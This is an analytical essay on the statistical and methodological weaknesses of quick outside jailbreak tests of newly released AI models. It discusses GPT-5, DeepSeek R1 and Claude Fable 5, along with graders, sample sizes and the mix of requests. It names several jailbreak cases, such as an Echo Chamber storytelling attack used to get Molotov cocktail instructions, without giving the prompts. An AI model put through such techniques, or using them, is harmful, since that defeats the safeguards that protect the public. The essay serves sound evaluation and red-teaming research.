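# Methodological weaknesses of quick outside safety tests of newly released AI models

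## What a quick outside safety test is

In a quick outside safety test, people who did not help build an AI model try to get harmful answers from it and publish the results within days or weeks of its release. Most testers work for security companies, but non-profits, academics, journalists and hobbyists also run these tests. Testers usually find that the model's safeguards fail. These safeguards are the training and filters that should stop the model from helping with, for example, weapons or self-harm. Such findings spread quickly and occasionally have large consequences. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described a jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. How much a finding means depends on what the tester asked, through which product, how many times, and who judged the answers. Testers often make these choices in a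 hurry.

### Putting a question to a model

A chat model takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. The same question can therefore get different answers, and one that the model normally refuses may occasionally get a full answer even though nothing has changed.

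The user's question is only part of what the model reads. The company running the product usually places standing instructions in front of it, the system prompt, and may put filters around the model as well. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one program picks out anything to do with biology and a second model then decides whether the user may see the answer. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it went through.)

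The access route determines which of these layers a tester meets. A consumer app such as ChatGPT comes with the company's own instructions and filters. The developer API, a paid connection for people writing software, lets the tester supply a system prompt or leave it out. Third-party hosts run some models on their own servers with their own settings. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the hardware can run it without filters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the system under test as a function, $R = L(P;\phi)$, where $P$ is the prompt, $R$ is the response, and $\phi$ stands for the system prompt, the temperature, the maximum length and every other setting. The same model can produce different results when $\phi$ changes. A tester is therefore always testing a "target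 system", which is the model together with its system prompt, filters, settings and access route.

A refusal is an answer that declines to help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it helps anyway, in one message or over several turns. Most jailbreaks in the news unlocked a single answer. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, and OpenAI made preventing those the core of its biological safeguards for GPT-5. Refusing and helping have also become harder to distinguish. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce what it calls safe completions, which give as much help as policy allows. A borderline biology question may get a general explanation without the working details, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

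That somebody is the grader. It may be a person, a crude text search for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with written instructions. If the grader $J$ gives 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate over $n$ requests is just an average:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent GPT-5 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse and judged 63 of the responses harmful, or 53%, as Quinn reported. The older GPT-4o gave 52 harmful responses, or 43%. CCDH described these as rates of harmful content and made no claim about attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. The difficulties are all in $J$, the choice of the 120 prompts, and the settings.

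### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By the next day, two security start-ups, NeuralTrust and SPLX, had published posts about getting past its safeguards. On 11 August, Tenable, a larger security company, announced that its researchers had also got past them within 24 hours of the release.

*GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes NeuralTrust's manual test of a model labelled gpt-5-chat. The test had a single objective, obtaining instructions for a Molotov cocktail, chosen "to validate feasibility". The results table has one row, with the outcome "Successful instance observed". Jordà called the results qualitative and removed the dangerous part of the output. The test is an existence proof, a demonstration that a failure can happen at least once, and Jordà presented it more or less as one. He gave no count of failed attempts.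 Tenable chose the same topic, needed four questions, and published screenshots. It also gave no count of attempts, and it did not state in the text which of the several GPT-5 models had answered.

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios, run against the model with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that SPLX had hardened. SPLX gave scores to two decimal places but did not publish the full set of prompts, identify the grader, explain how it computed the scores or state how often it repeated each prompt. The scenarios also did not only cover dangerous behavior. One of the four categories, "business alignment", includes promoting a competitor and taking on tasks outside the product's purpose. A bank might well care about these behaviors in its chatbot, but they have little to do with whether the model will help someone build a bomb.

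SecurityWeek then reported the results under the headline *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* (a red team is a group that attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Only SPLX had written "nearly unusable", and only about the raw model, without any system prompt. The article included that qualification, but the headline omitted it and attributed the warning to red teams in the plural. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* converted SPLX's overall score of 11 for the raw model into a failure rate of 89%, which is correct only if the score is the percentage of attacks the model withstood. A page from UNU, the United Nations University, repeated the percentages and described SPLX's basic prompt as "standard ChatGPT safety", although SPLX calls it a minimal, generic layer in its method section.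 One subheading in Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours* reads "GPT-5 clearly less robust". An international monitor of AI incidents and hazards also listed NeuralTrust's one successful instance, under the title *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (OECD, 2025).

By contrast, OpenAI said it had brought in over 400 outside testers and experts, who spent more than 5,000 hours red-teaming the model before launch. When reporters asked about the bypasses, a spokesperson said the company was "continually improving safeguards", according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

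The results of a day's outside testing contradict those of thousands of hours of earlier testing much less than the headlines suggest, because OpenAI's system card already contained failures. Microsoft's red team, which ran close to a million automated conversations besides its manual work, had told OpenAI that tailored attacks over several turns may occasionally succeed, though they take considerable effort and the harm is mostly moderate. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained specific information of practical use for a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote that it was patching it. When OpenAI ran known jailbreaks against gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions,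 about one in fifteen responses to prompts about non-violent crime was unsafe, compared with one in two hundred for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model.

A single Molotov recipe is quite compatible with those numbers. It could not tell anyone whether they were right.

OpenAI's account is also incomplete. The passage on known jailbreaks does not give the number of prompts, the names of the techniques, or an error rate for the language models that did the grading. The outside red-teaming concentrated on gpt-5-thinking, so the large total of hours is only indirect evidence about gpt-5-main. OpenAI also kept part of its safeguards report private, saying the details might help attackers. That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the work, a problem SPLX's readers also face with SPLX's tests.

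### Who runs these tests, and what they gain

All three GPT-5 posts end by promoting something for sale. SPLX closed with a free scan and a contact link, Tenable with its product for monitoring AI use inside companies, and Jordà with the advice that red teaming and an "AI gateway" can mitigate the problem, above a button for booking a demo. This doesn't make the findings false, but it means a firm that spends a day testing a new model and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write about it, so the published posts are a skewed sample of the tests people ran.

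Non-profits don't sell scanners, but they do need attention, funding and influence over policy. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, regularly publishes stress tests of new models. Its *Security Stress Test* (2026) of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported attack success rates of 98 to 100% in every domain. Six months later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests under attack, compared with 0.3% without an attack. None of the GPT-5 posts gave a baseline like the 0.3%. Non-profits don't always get striking results, though. As one of OpenAI's invited testers, FAR.AI had spent 80 hours on GPT-5 and found several partial weaknesses, but no complete bypass that preserved the quality of the output.

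A campaign group wants to change the rules. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reported that CCDH used its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o to call on EU regulators to intervene under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The comparison would have been a poor basis for that call if it had found GPT-5 safer.

Academics need publications, and a high attack success rate helps them promote a new attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers routinely use such rates to argue that one method beats another, and they argue that the evidence often doesn't support that conclusion. Small independent groups want to be noticed. Jay (2025), in *A Theory-Grounded Red-Teaming Benchmark (GPT-5 vs Claude Opus 4.1)*, tested GPT-5's refusals with 100 prompts three weeks after launch, on behalf of a group called Aluna Labs. Journalists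 get a story, whether they run their own test or, as with GPT-5, mostly report vendors' tests. Hobbyists get the satisfaction of being first. Many of them post jailbreaks straight to social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, partly blame this on developers, who often have two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, so that even experienced researchers struggle to find the right one.

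### Why outside tests matter anyway

The developer has the opposite incentive, because it is about to sell the product it is testing. It writes the policy, picks the tests, builds the graders that apply the policy, and decides which results to publish. Even a conscientious developer will miss problems it did not think to measure. In October 2025, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 on two new tests, one for conversations about mental health and one for users' emotional reliance on the model. The August version scored 0.273 and 0.507 out of 1, and an updated version scored 0.926 and 0.976. Neither test existed when the August version launched, so nobody reading the launch documents could have known there was a problem of that size.

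Invited testers fill some of the gap, but on the developer's terms. They depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists this potential conflict of interest among the weak points of current practice. Invited testers also tend to work on a product that is still changing. Microsoft tested several intermediate versions of gpt-5-thinking, and some of the biology testing for GPT-5 used earlier versions and a prototype of the monitoring system. Anyone with an account can test the released product on launch day without an invitation.

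Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every serious flaw themselves, least of all in uses they never planned for, and that outsiders bring subject knowledge, new approaches, independence and speed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources that appeared afterwards, most of them from third parties. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while the third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But the study was about social impacts and covered jailbreaks marginally at most. It also kept only the peer-reviewed third-party studies from its literature search, which would have excluded a vendor's post from the day after a launch. The result therefore supports outside testing in general but gives rather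 little support to quick tests.

Quick tests have weaknesses at every stage. A tester may report one success in a way that implies how often such attacks succeed. The requests may be too few, too easy, or unlike anything a real attacker would ask. The tester may also reach the model through a route that lacks protections ordinary users have, or adds some they don't. Results depend on how many times the tester repeats a request and how long they spend trying. Graders mistake some harmless answers for dangerous ones and some dangerous answers for harmless ones. An answer that looks dangerous may be wrong, or may repeat what any search engine returns. If the tester doesn't publish the prompts, other people can't directly check which of these problems occurred.

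## Deciding what the test is meant to show

A tester who gets a harmful answer out of a new model could be trying to show that the model gave, at least once, help its safeguards should have stopped; that it does so at some rate, say on 5% of requests for help with fraud; or that one system is safer than another. A launch-day test can easily show that a failure exists, but testers are tempted to report that evidence as a rate or a ranking.

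A tester can show that a model is capable of giving a harmful answer with one genuine example. Estimating how often it does so requires counting attempts as well as failures, using requests drawn from a population the tester can describe. A comparison requires measuring two such rates in the same way, and often a great many attempts. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and its successor to 0.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is about 23%.

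### What one harmful answer settles

One harmful answer is enough to show that a system can give such an answer, provided it is authentic and came from the system the tester names. This holds even if the topic is odd or two hundred earlier attempts failed. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance that the finding is false. According to Kaur's analysis, if a procedure reports failures that aren't real with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system can fail in this way by up to $1/\varepsilon$. That is a factor of twenty when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, and two when it is 50%.

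The first days of Claude Fable 5 show how a dispute over a test can centre on whether the outputs are authentic. The AI company Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Shortly afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

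Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, and SecurityWeek's article doesn't say which model Anthropic thought had written the answers. Still, a mix-up is possible, because an answer in a Fable 5 session may come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it notifies the user of the switch, but a cropped screenshot wouldn't show the notice. A careful tester therefore keeps the complete record, including the model's name, the time and any notice of a switch.

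Even an authentic screenshot of a harmful answer tells readers almost nothing about how often the model gives such answers, because it could be the result of one attempt or of ten thousand. If the tester also reports the number of attempts, the same answer can be evidence that the rate is low. For example, getting exactly one harmful answer from 520 independent requests is almost seven times as probable when the true rate is 0.5% as when it is 1%. Readers can learn even less from the screenshot about whether a different, untested model would have done better.

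### Defining the quantity

A tester who wants a rate has to say what it is a rate of. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measured number is supposed to estimate the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define it for jailbreaks through a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here $s$ is the success criterion, the rule that says whether a given response to a given request counts as a failure. It is the verdict an ideal expert would reach, and the grader $J$ is the tester's imperfect substitute for it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests and how common each one is. $\mathcal{C}$ covers the conditions, such as the attacker's access, time, knowledge and method. If the attack changes a request $P$ into $\tau(P)$, and the tester takes one answer per request, the estimand is

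$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s\big(L(\tau(P)); P\big) = 1 \,\right]$$

$\alpha$ is the probability that a request drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and attacked under conditions $\mathcal{C}$ gets an answer that $s$ classifies as a failure. The tester also needs a rule for combining repeated attempts, because the probability that at least one of several hundred answers is harmful is a different estimand from the probability that a single answer is harmful.

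Each of these choices can change $\alpha$ even when the model stays the same. For instance, SPLX's overall score for GPT-5 depended partly on the weight of its "business alignment" scenarios in $\mathcal{D}$.

Much of the argument about Fable 5 was over what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny counted answers that the model gave after some coaxing. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that talking a model out of its conversational refusals is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Because they used different definitions, both could be describing the same screenshots accurately.

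Anthropic's criterion is sensible, but a tester in June could not have applied it in any detail, because Anthropic published its list of the cyber uses that the classifiers should and shouldn't block only after the model returned in July. The list runs from prohibited uses such as ransomware, through high-risk and low-risk "dual use" work, to benign tasks such as debugging. The company expects the classifiers to allow many low-risk requests and to block many others purely as a safety margin. A tester who gets an answer to a low-risk request may therefore have got past a classifier, or the classifier may have worked as intended.

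A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study in which a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would agree on every case, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### Comparing two systems

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands would support the claim being made. The second, measurement validity, requires that each measured rate be a sound measure of its own estimand.

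Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. If the trial is large enough, that is evidence that the new treatment keeps people alive longer. But suppose survival had been measured after two years for the new treatment and after three for standard care. The standard-care group would have had an extra year in which to die. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise but would not fix the comparison. No reasonable medical study would do this, but the researchers found published jailbreak studies that did the equivalent by giving one method hundreds of attempts per request and the other only one.

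Quick tests can come close to the medical version. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI systems, runs each new model through its catalogue of known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. But 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended access three days after the release, so the newest model had the shortest follow-up. Hall marked the 11 with an asterisk and called it a minimum, but still interpreted the three numbers as a steady improvement.

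The improvement may well be real, since Fable 5 came with stronger classifiers and the drop is large. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how many entries 0DIN tried on Fable 5, so nobody can work out how much of the drop came from the interruption. A catalogue of old attacks also makes a new model look somewhat safer than it is, because its developer has had time to prepare for those attacks.

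In an earlier version of the argument, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concluded that researchers generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. The later conditions allow a well-designed comparison, but they are demanding. Even when two tests are meant to estimate the same quantity, a grader that makes more mistakes on one model's answers can produce a false difference between the models.

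FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is closer to what a ranking needs. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. The test has a single estimand, measured in dollars, that clearly bears on which model an attacker would choose.

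### What a clean result shows

A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, but no number of refusals can prove it. They can only put a ceiling on the rate. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. The usual ceiling is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

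The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30.

If a model refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test, the rule gives an upper bound of 6% on its failure rate, and the exact formula gives 5.8%. The tester therefore can't rule out that the model fails about once in seventeen tries. Refusals on all 520 AdvBench prompts lower the upper bound to 0.57%, but Kaur points out that a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still refuse every prompt 59% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

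The tries have to be independent, but often they aren't. Test sets often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the usual statistical correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. The problem is worse when testers adapt as they go. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

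Developers' clean results need the same care. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The rule of three can't turn that into a rate, because it requires the number of attempts rather than hours. Anthropic also said that the model had complied with zero harmful single-message requests in one partner's cyberattack tests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The rule would apply to this result, but the launch page doesn't give the number of requests. The upper limit on the compliance rate would be 3% for 100 requests and 0.3% for 1,000. Repeating each request with 30 techniques adds attempts, but they are far from independent.

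The ceiling also holds only for requests like those in the test. A model can refuse every prompt in a public collection and still answer the ones real attackers send, and the calculation doesn't account for this. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. A safety test can likewise record zero failures because its grader was careless.

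Two sound tests can therefore appear to disagree. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it mitigated those attacks, so the institute and FAR.AI probably did not attack the same system.

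### Developer claims that one counterexample can refute

Developers rarely write that a model will never fail, so a tester who wants to contradict a developer's claim has to read its wording closely. Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 are good practice because they vary so much. They appear on the launch page, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique.

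| Anthropic's claim | Effect of one genuine counterexample |
|---|---|
| No tester had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June | Refutes it, if the jailbreak is universal and somebody had found it by then |
| One partner's tests produced no harmful answers to single-message cyberattack requests | Leaves the partner's result standing, but shows that it doesn't extend to every such request |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | None: fifty independent tries could produce at least one success up to 40% of the time |
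| Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests were the most robust of any model the partner tested | None, without the same test on the other models |
| Preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible | Supports it, if the jailbreak is universal |

The claims that sound most absolute are mostly reports of what someone had or hadn't found by a certain date. A June statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak would still be true if someone discovered one in August. The discovery would refute only the conclusion some readers had drawn, that no such jailbreak existed.

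Statements of what a safeguard is for are easier to test. According to Anthropic's July list, the classifiers should block all prohibited uses, so one working piece of ransomware from Fable 5 would show that they had failed to do so. In a later system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a term it had by then defined in a published draft scale. A tester could provide that evidence with a single example.

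### If every model can be jailbroken

Some people in the field find existence proofs trivial, since every model can fail if somebody tries hard enough. The premise is well supported. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and Anthropic's June statement says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. A reader who already accepts that any model can fail learns very little from seeing one produce a Molotov recipe.

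But "every model can be jailbroken" leaves out how much effort it takes. The institute also found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A finding that includes the effort can therefore be informative even when the jailbreak itself is expected. That effort has to include the tester's failed attempts. Tenable needed four questions in the conversation it published, which would be much more impressive if that was its first attempt than if it was its fiftieth.

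If a tester commits in advance to a single attempt and it succeeds, the system's failure rate is probably not tiny, because a system that fails less than 5% of the time would produce that result less than 5% of the time. This inference doesn't hold if the tester would not have reported a refusal, or if hundreds of people try on launch day and we hear only from one who succeeded.

A test's breadth matters at least as much as the effort put into it. The news site The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. This result proves that such a technique exists and gives its success rate over a defined list of requests, which is far more than a single answer could show.

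By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding was at the other end of the range. Anthropic classed the technique as minor, describing it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had just lost its main product, so it had an interest in saying this. The argument is still hard to dismiss, because the institute has found something in every system, and a policy of recalling any model with a jailbreak would therefore amount to a ban.

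Anthropic's draft severity scale is meant to separate the cases. It scores a cyber jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. If a technique adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding counts as "informational". The developer of the tested model wrote the scale. It also gives no credit for showing that a published claim was false, although that is one of the better reasons to publish an existence proof. Still, testers doing quick evaluations could report breadth and effort separately in two sentences, which few of them do now.

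### From one answer to a headline

A model that has given one harmful answer may refuse the same request a minute later, although the word "jailbroken" suggests a lasting change, as it does for a phone. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said of the guardrails against cyberattacks that "that restriction was bypassed within days". A reader would naturally take this to mean that the restriction no longer worked, which is a claim about how often it fails. The headline of Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported a breach that had extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. Anthropic disputed that any such breach had happened.

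Even a careful test can be reported as showing more than it did. The Decoder put the subheading "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard" above its account of the GPT-5.5 result. The institute had tested every request on a list, but the list covered only one subject, and a configuration problem had kept the institute from checking OpenAI's final version.

Comparative words, such as "with ease" and "less robust" in the coverage of GPT-5, imply a ranking even when no comparison is given. Hall's "We Already Had 11" sounds like a measurement, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many 0DIN had tried.

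Reporters copy the sentence testers use to summarize their result, so its wording affects how the result is reported. "We jailbroke the new model in a day" invites readings that go beyond what the test showed. A summary that includes the test conditions is harder to inflate: "In 3 of 40 attempts on launch day, through the developer API with no system prompt, the model gave instructions for a Molotov cocktail; we tested no other model."

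## Choosing the harmful requests

An attack success rate is an average over a list of requests, so a different list can give a different rate even if the model, attack and grader stay the same. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on requests from five public test sets, all based on the usage policies of large AI companies, and graded every answer with all five sets' methods. When only the requests changed, the share of unsafe answers typically varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Changing the grader had an even larger effect. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank, but one mid-ranked model, tuned for finance, spanned nine of the 13 places depending on the combination of requests and grader. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the choice of benchmark explained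 15.1% of the variation in measured safety, compared with 0.5% for the design of the software built around the model.

### Cisco's fifty requests

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Cisco announced that it had jailbroken the model with a 100% success rate. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran a program that automatically searched for a jailbreak for each one. They set the temperature to 0, used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50. The attacks succeeded on 26% of the requests with OpenAI's o1 and on 36% to 96% with the other models, according to SecurityWeek.

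Fortune (2025) described the test as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, which confuses the requests with the attack. The 50 items were things a malicious user might want, and Cisco's program then searched for a way to make the model provide each one.

The random draw is a strength that most quick tests lack. When a tester picks requests by hand, the rate describes only those requests, and a tester who knows a model's weak topics can unintentionally get a high rate. Cisco's result extends to the rest of the collection it sampled. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests to R1, so R1's true rate under that attack is very probably above 94%. For o1, 13 out of 50 gives a range of about 16% to 40%, so R1 was clearly the weaker of the two on these requests. But fifty requests are too few to distinguish R1 from the model that scored 96%. That model refused twice, and if two refusals were distributed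 at random among the two models' 100 results, both would belong to the same model about half the time.

*HarmBench* (2024) lists 400 text requests of several kinds. 100 of them ask for copyrighted material, so a random fifty should include about a dozen of these. Few people who read that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" will have thought of copyright infringement. Cisco's method section mentions seven categories of harm, but its summary says the fifty requests covered six. If copyright was the missing category, Cisco can't have sampled at random from all 400, because fewer than one in a million such samples would contain no copyright requests.

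In either case, each category had only seven or eight requests on average. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, so the test is weak evidence about, for example, how R1 handles requests about chemical weapons. It provides no evidence for Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged the model's safety. Testing that would require comparing models that differ in little besides their training. Cisco's researchers have since become more cautious about single numbers. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) warn that a success rate from one-message attacks may not be enough to base a safety decision on, because attacks over several messages rank the models differently.

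### Requests that aren't harmful

Even a random sample of requests gives a misleading failure rate if the list it comes from includes many that models should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had published in 2024, with ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Without any attack, models had "failed" on 31% to 52% of the requests, and on 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Either these models had hardly any safeguards or many of the requests didn't call for a refusal. The companies' policies can't reasonably be read to forbid answering some of the adult-content requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work.

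Chouldechova and colleagues then checked each of the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They found one clear violation, a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, along with seven borderline requests and two clearly harmless ones. Many of the ten were phrased as questions about whether the model *could* do something and lacked the detail it needed to do it. Llama 3 responded to a request for help producing social media posts for a campaign by asking for more information. For a request for persuasive telephone scripts, it wrote a template with blanks for the candidate's name and office.

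Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. A model that refused that request and answered the other nine would score 90% in this category, arguably without breaking any rule. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

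The borderline verdicts are debatable because OpenAI's policy also prohibited "facilitating" campaigning, and a strict reader could apply that word to general advice. Even then, a fifth of the category would be mislabelled. Chouldechova and colleagues published a request-by-request review of this category only, so the same proportions may not hold for the other 150 requests.

Bad test items seem to be common in safety tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. The figure comes from an automated auditor, which makes mistakes, and it includes faulty grading as well as faulty requests.

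A tester can prevent much of this by writing next to each request which rule in the developer's policy an answer would break and what the answer would have to contain to break it. The note needs the policy's date, since OpenAI, for example, has revised its policy several times. Other standards are also defensible, and a campaign group may well think a company's rules on eating disorders are too lax. But if the policy allows the answer, the group has found fault with the policy and not necessarily with the safeguards.

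Running the requests without any attack is another easy check. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request when the testers asked directly, so its near-total failure under attack can't be due to requests it would have answered anyway. Cisco describes no such run for R1, so readers can't tell how much of the 100% attack success rate came from the jailbreaks.

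### The mix of categories

If a share $w_c$ of the requests belongs to category $c$, and the model gives harmful answers to a fraction $r_c$ of the requests in that category, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

The tester chooses the weights $w_c$, often without thinking about it, and they can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A is strict about weapons and lax about copyright, while model B is mediocre at both:

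| | Weapons requests | Copyright requests | Overall, 80 weapons and 20 copyright | Overall, 20 weapons and 80 copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% | 16% | 49% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 22% | 28% |

Model A is safer on the first list and model B is safer on the second, although neither model has changed. With these invented numbers, the ranking reverses when requests about weapons make up two-thirds of the list.

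If one model is safer than another in every category, no shared list can reverse their order, but testing them on different lists can. For example, a hypothetical model C might give harmful answers to 25% of weapons requests and 65% of copyright requests, which is worse than A in both categories. If one tester runs C on the first list and another runs A on the second, C will score 33% and A 49%, and anyone comparing the two published numbers will conclude that C is safer. Readers make this kind of comparison whenever they compare one firm's launch-day score with another's.

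The effect isn't always large. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared how often models refuse requests about different demographic groups. To correct for some groups appearing more often in toxic requests than others, they calculated refusal rates separately for toxic and harmless requests, then averaged them with the same weights for every group. This changed the rates by at most about two percentage points.

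There is no single correct way to weight the categories of harmful requests. A tester could weight them by how often real users make each kind of request, but few outsiders have that data. Weighting by how much damage an answer could do requires judgment. Equal weights are also a choice, because they count defamation as much as weapons of mass destruction. A careful tester therefore publishes the rate and the number of requests for each category, so that readers can apply their own weights.

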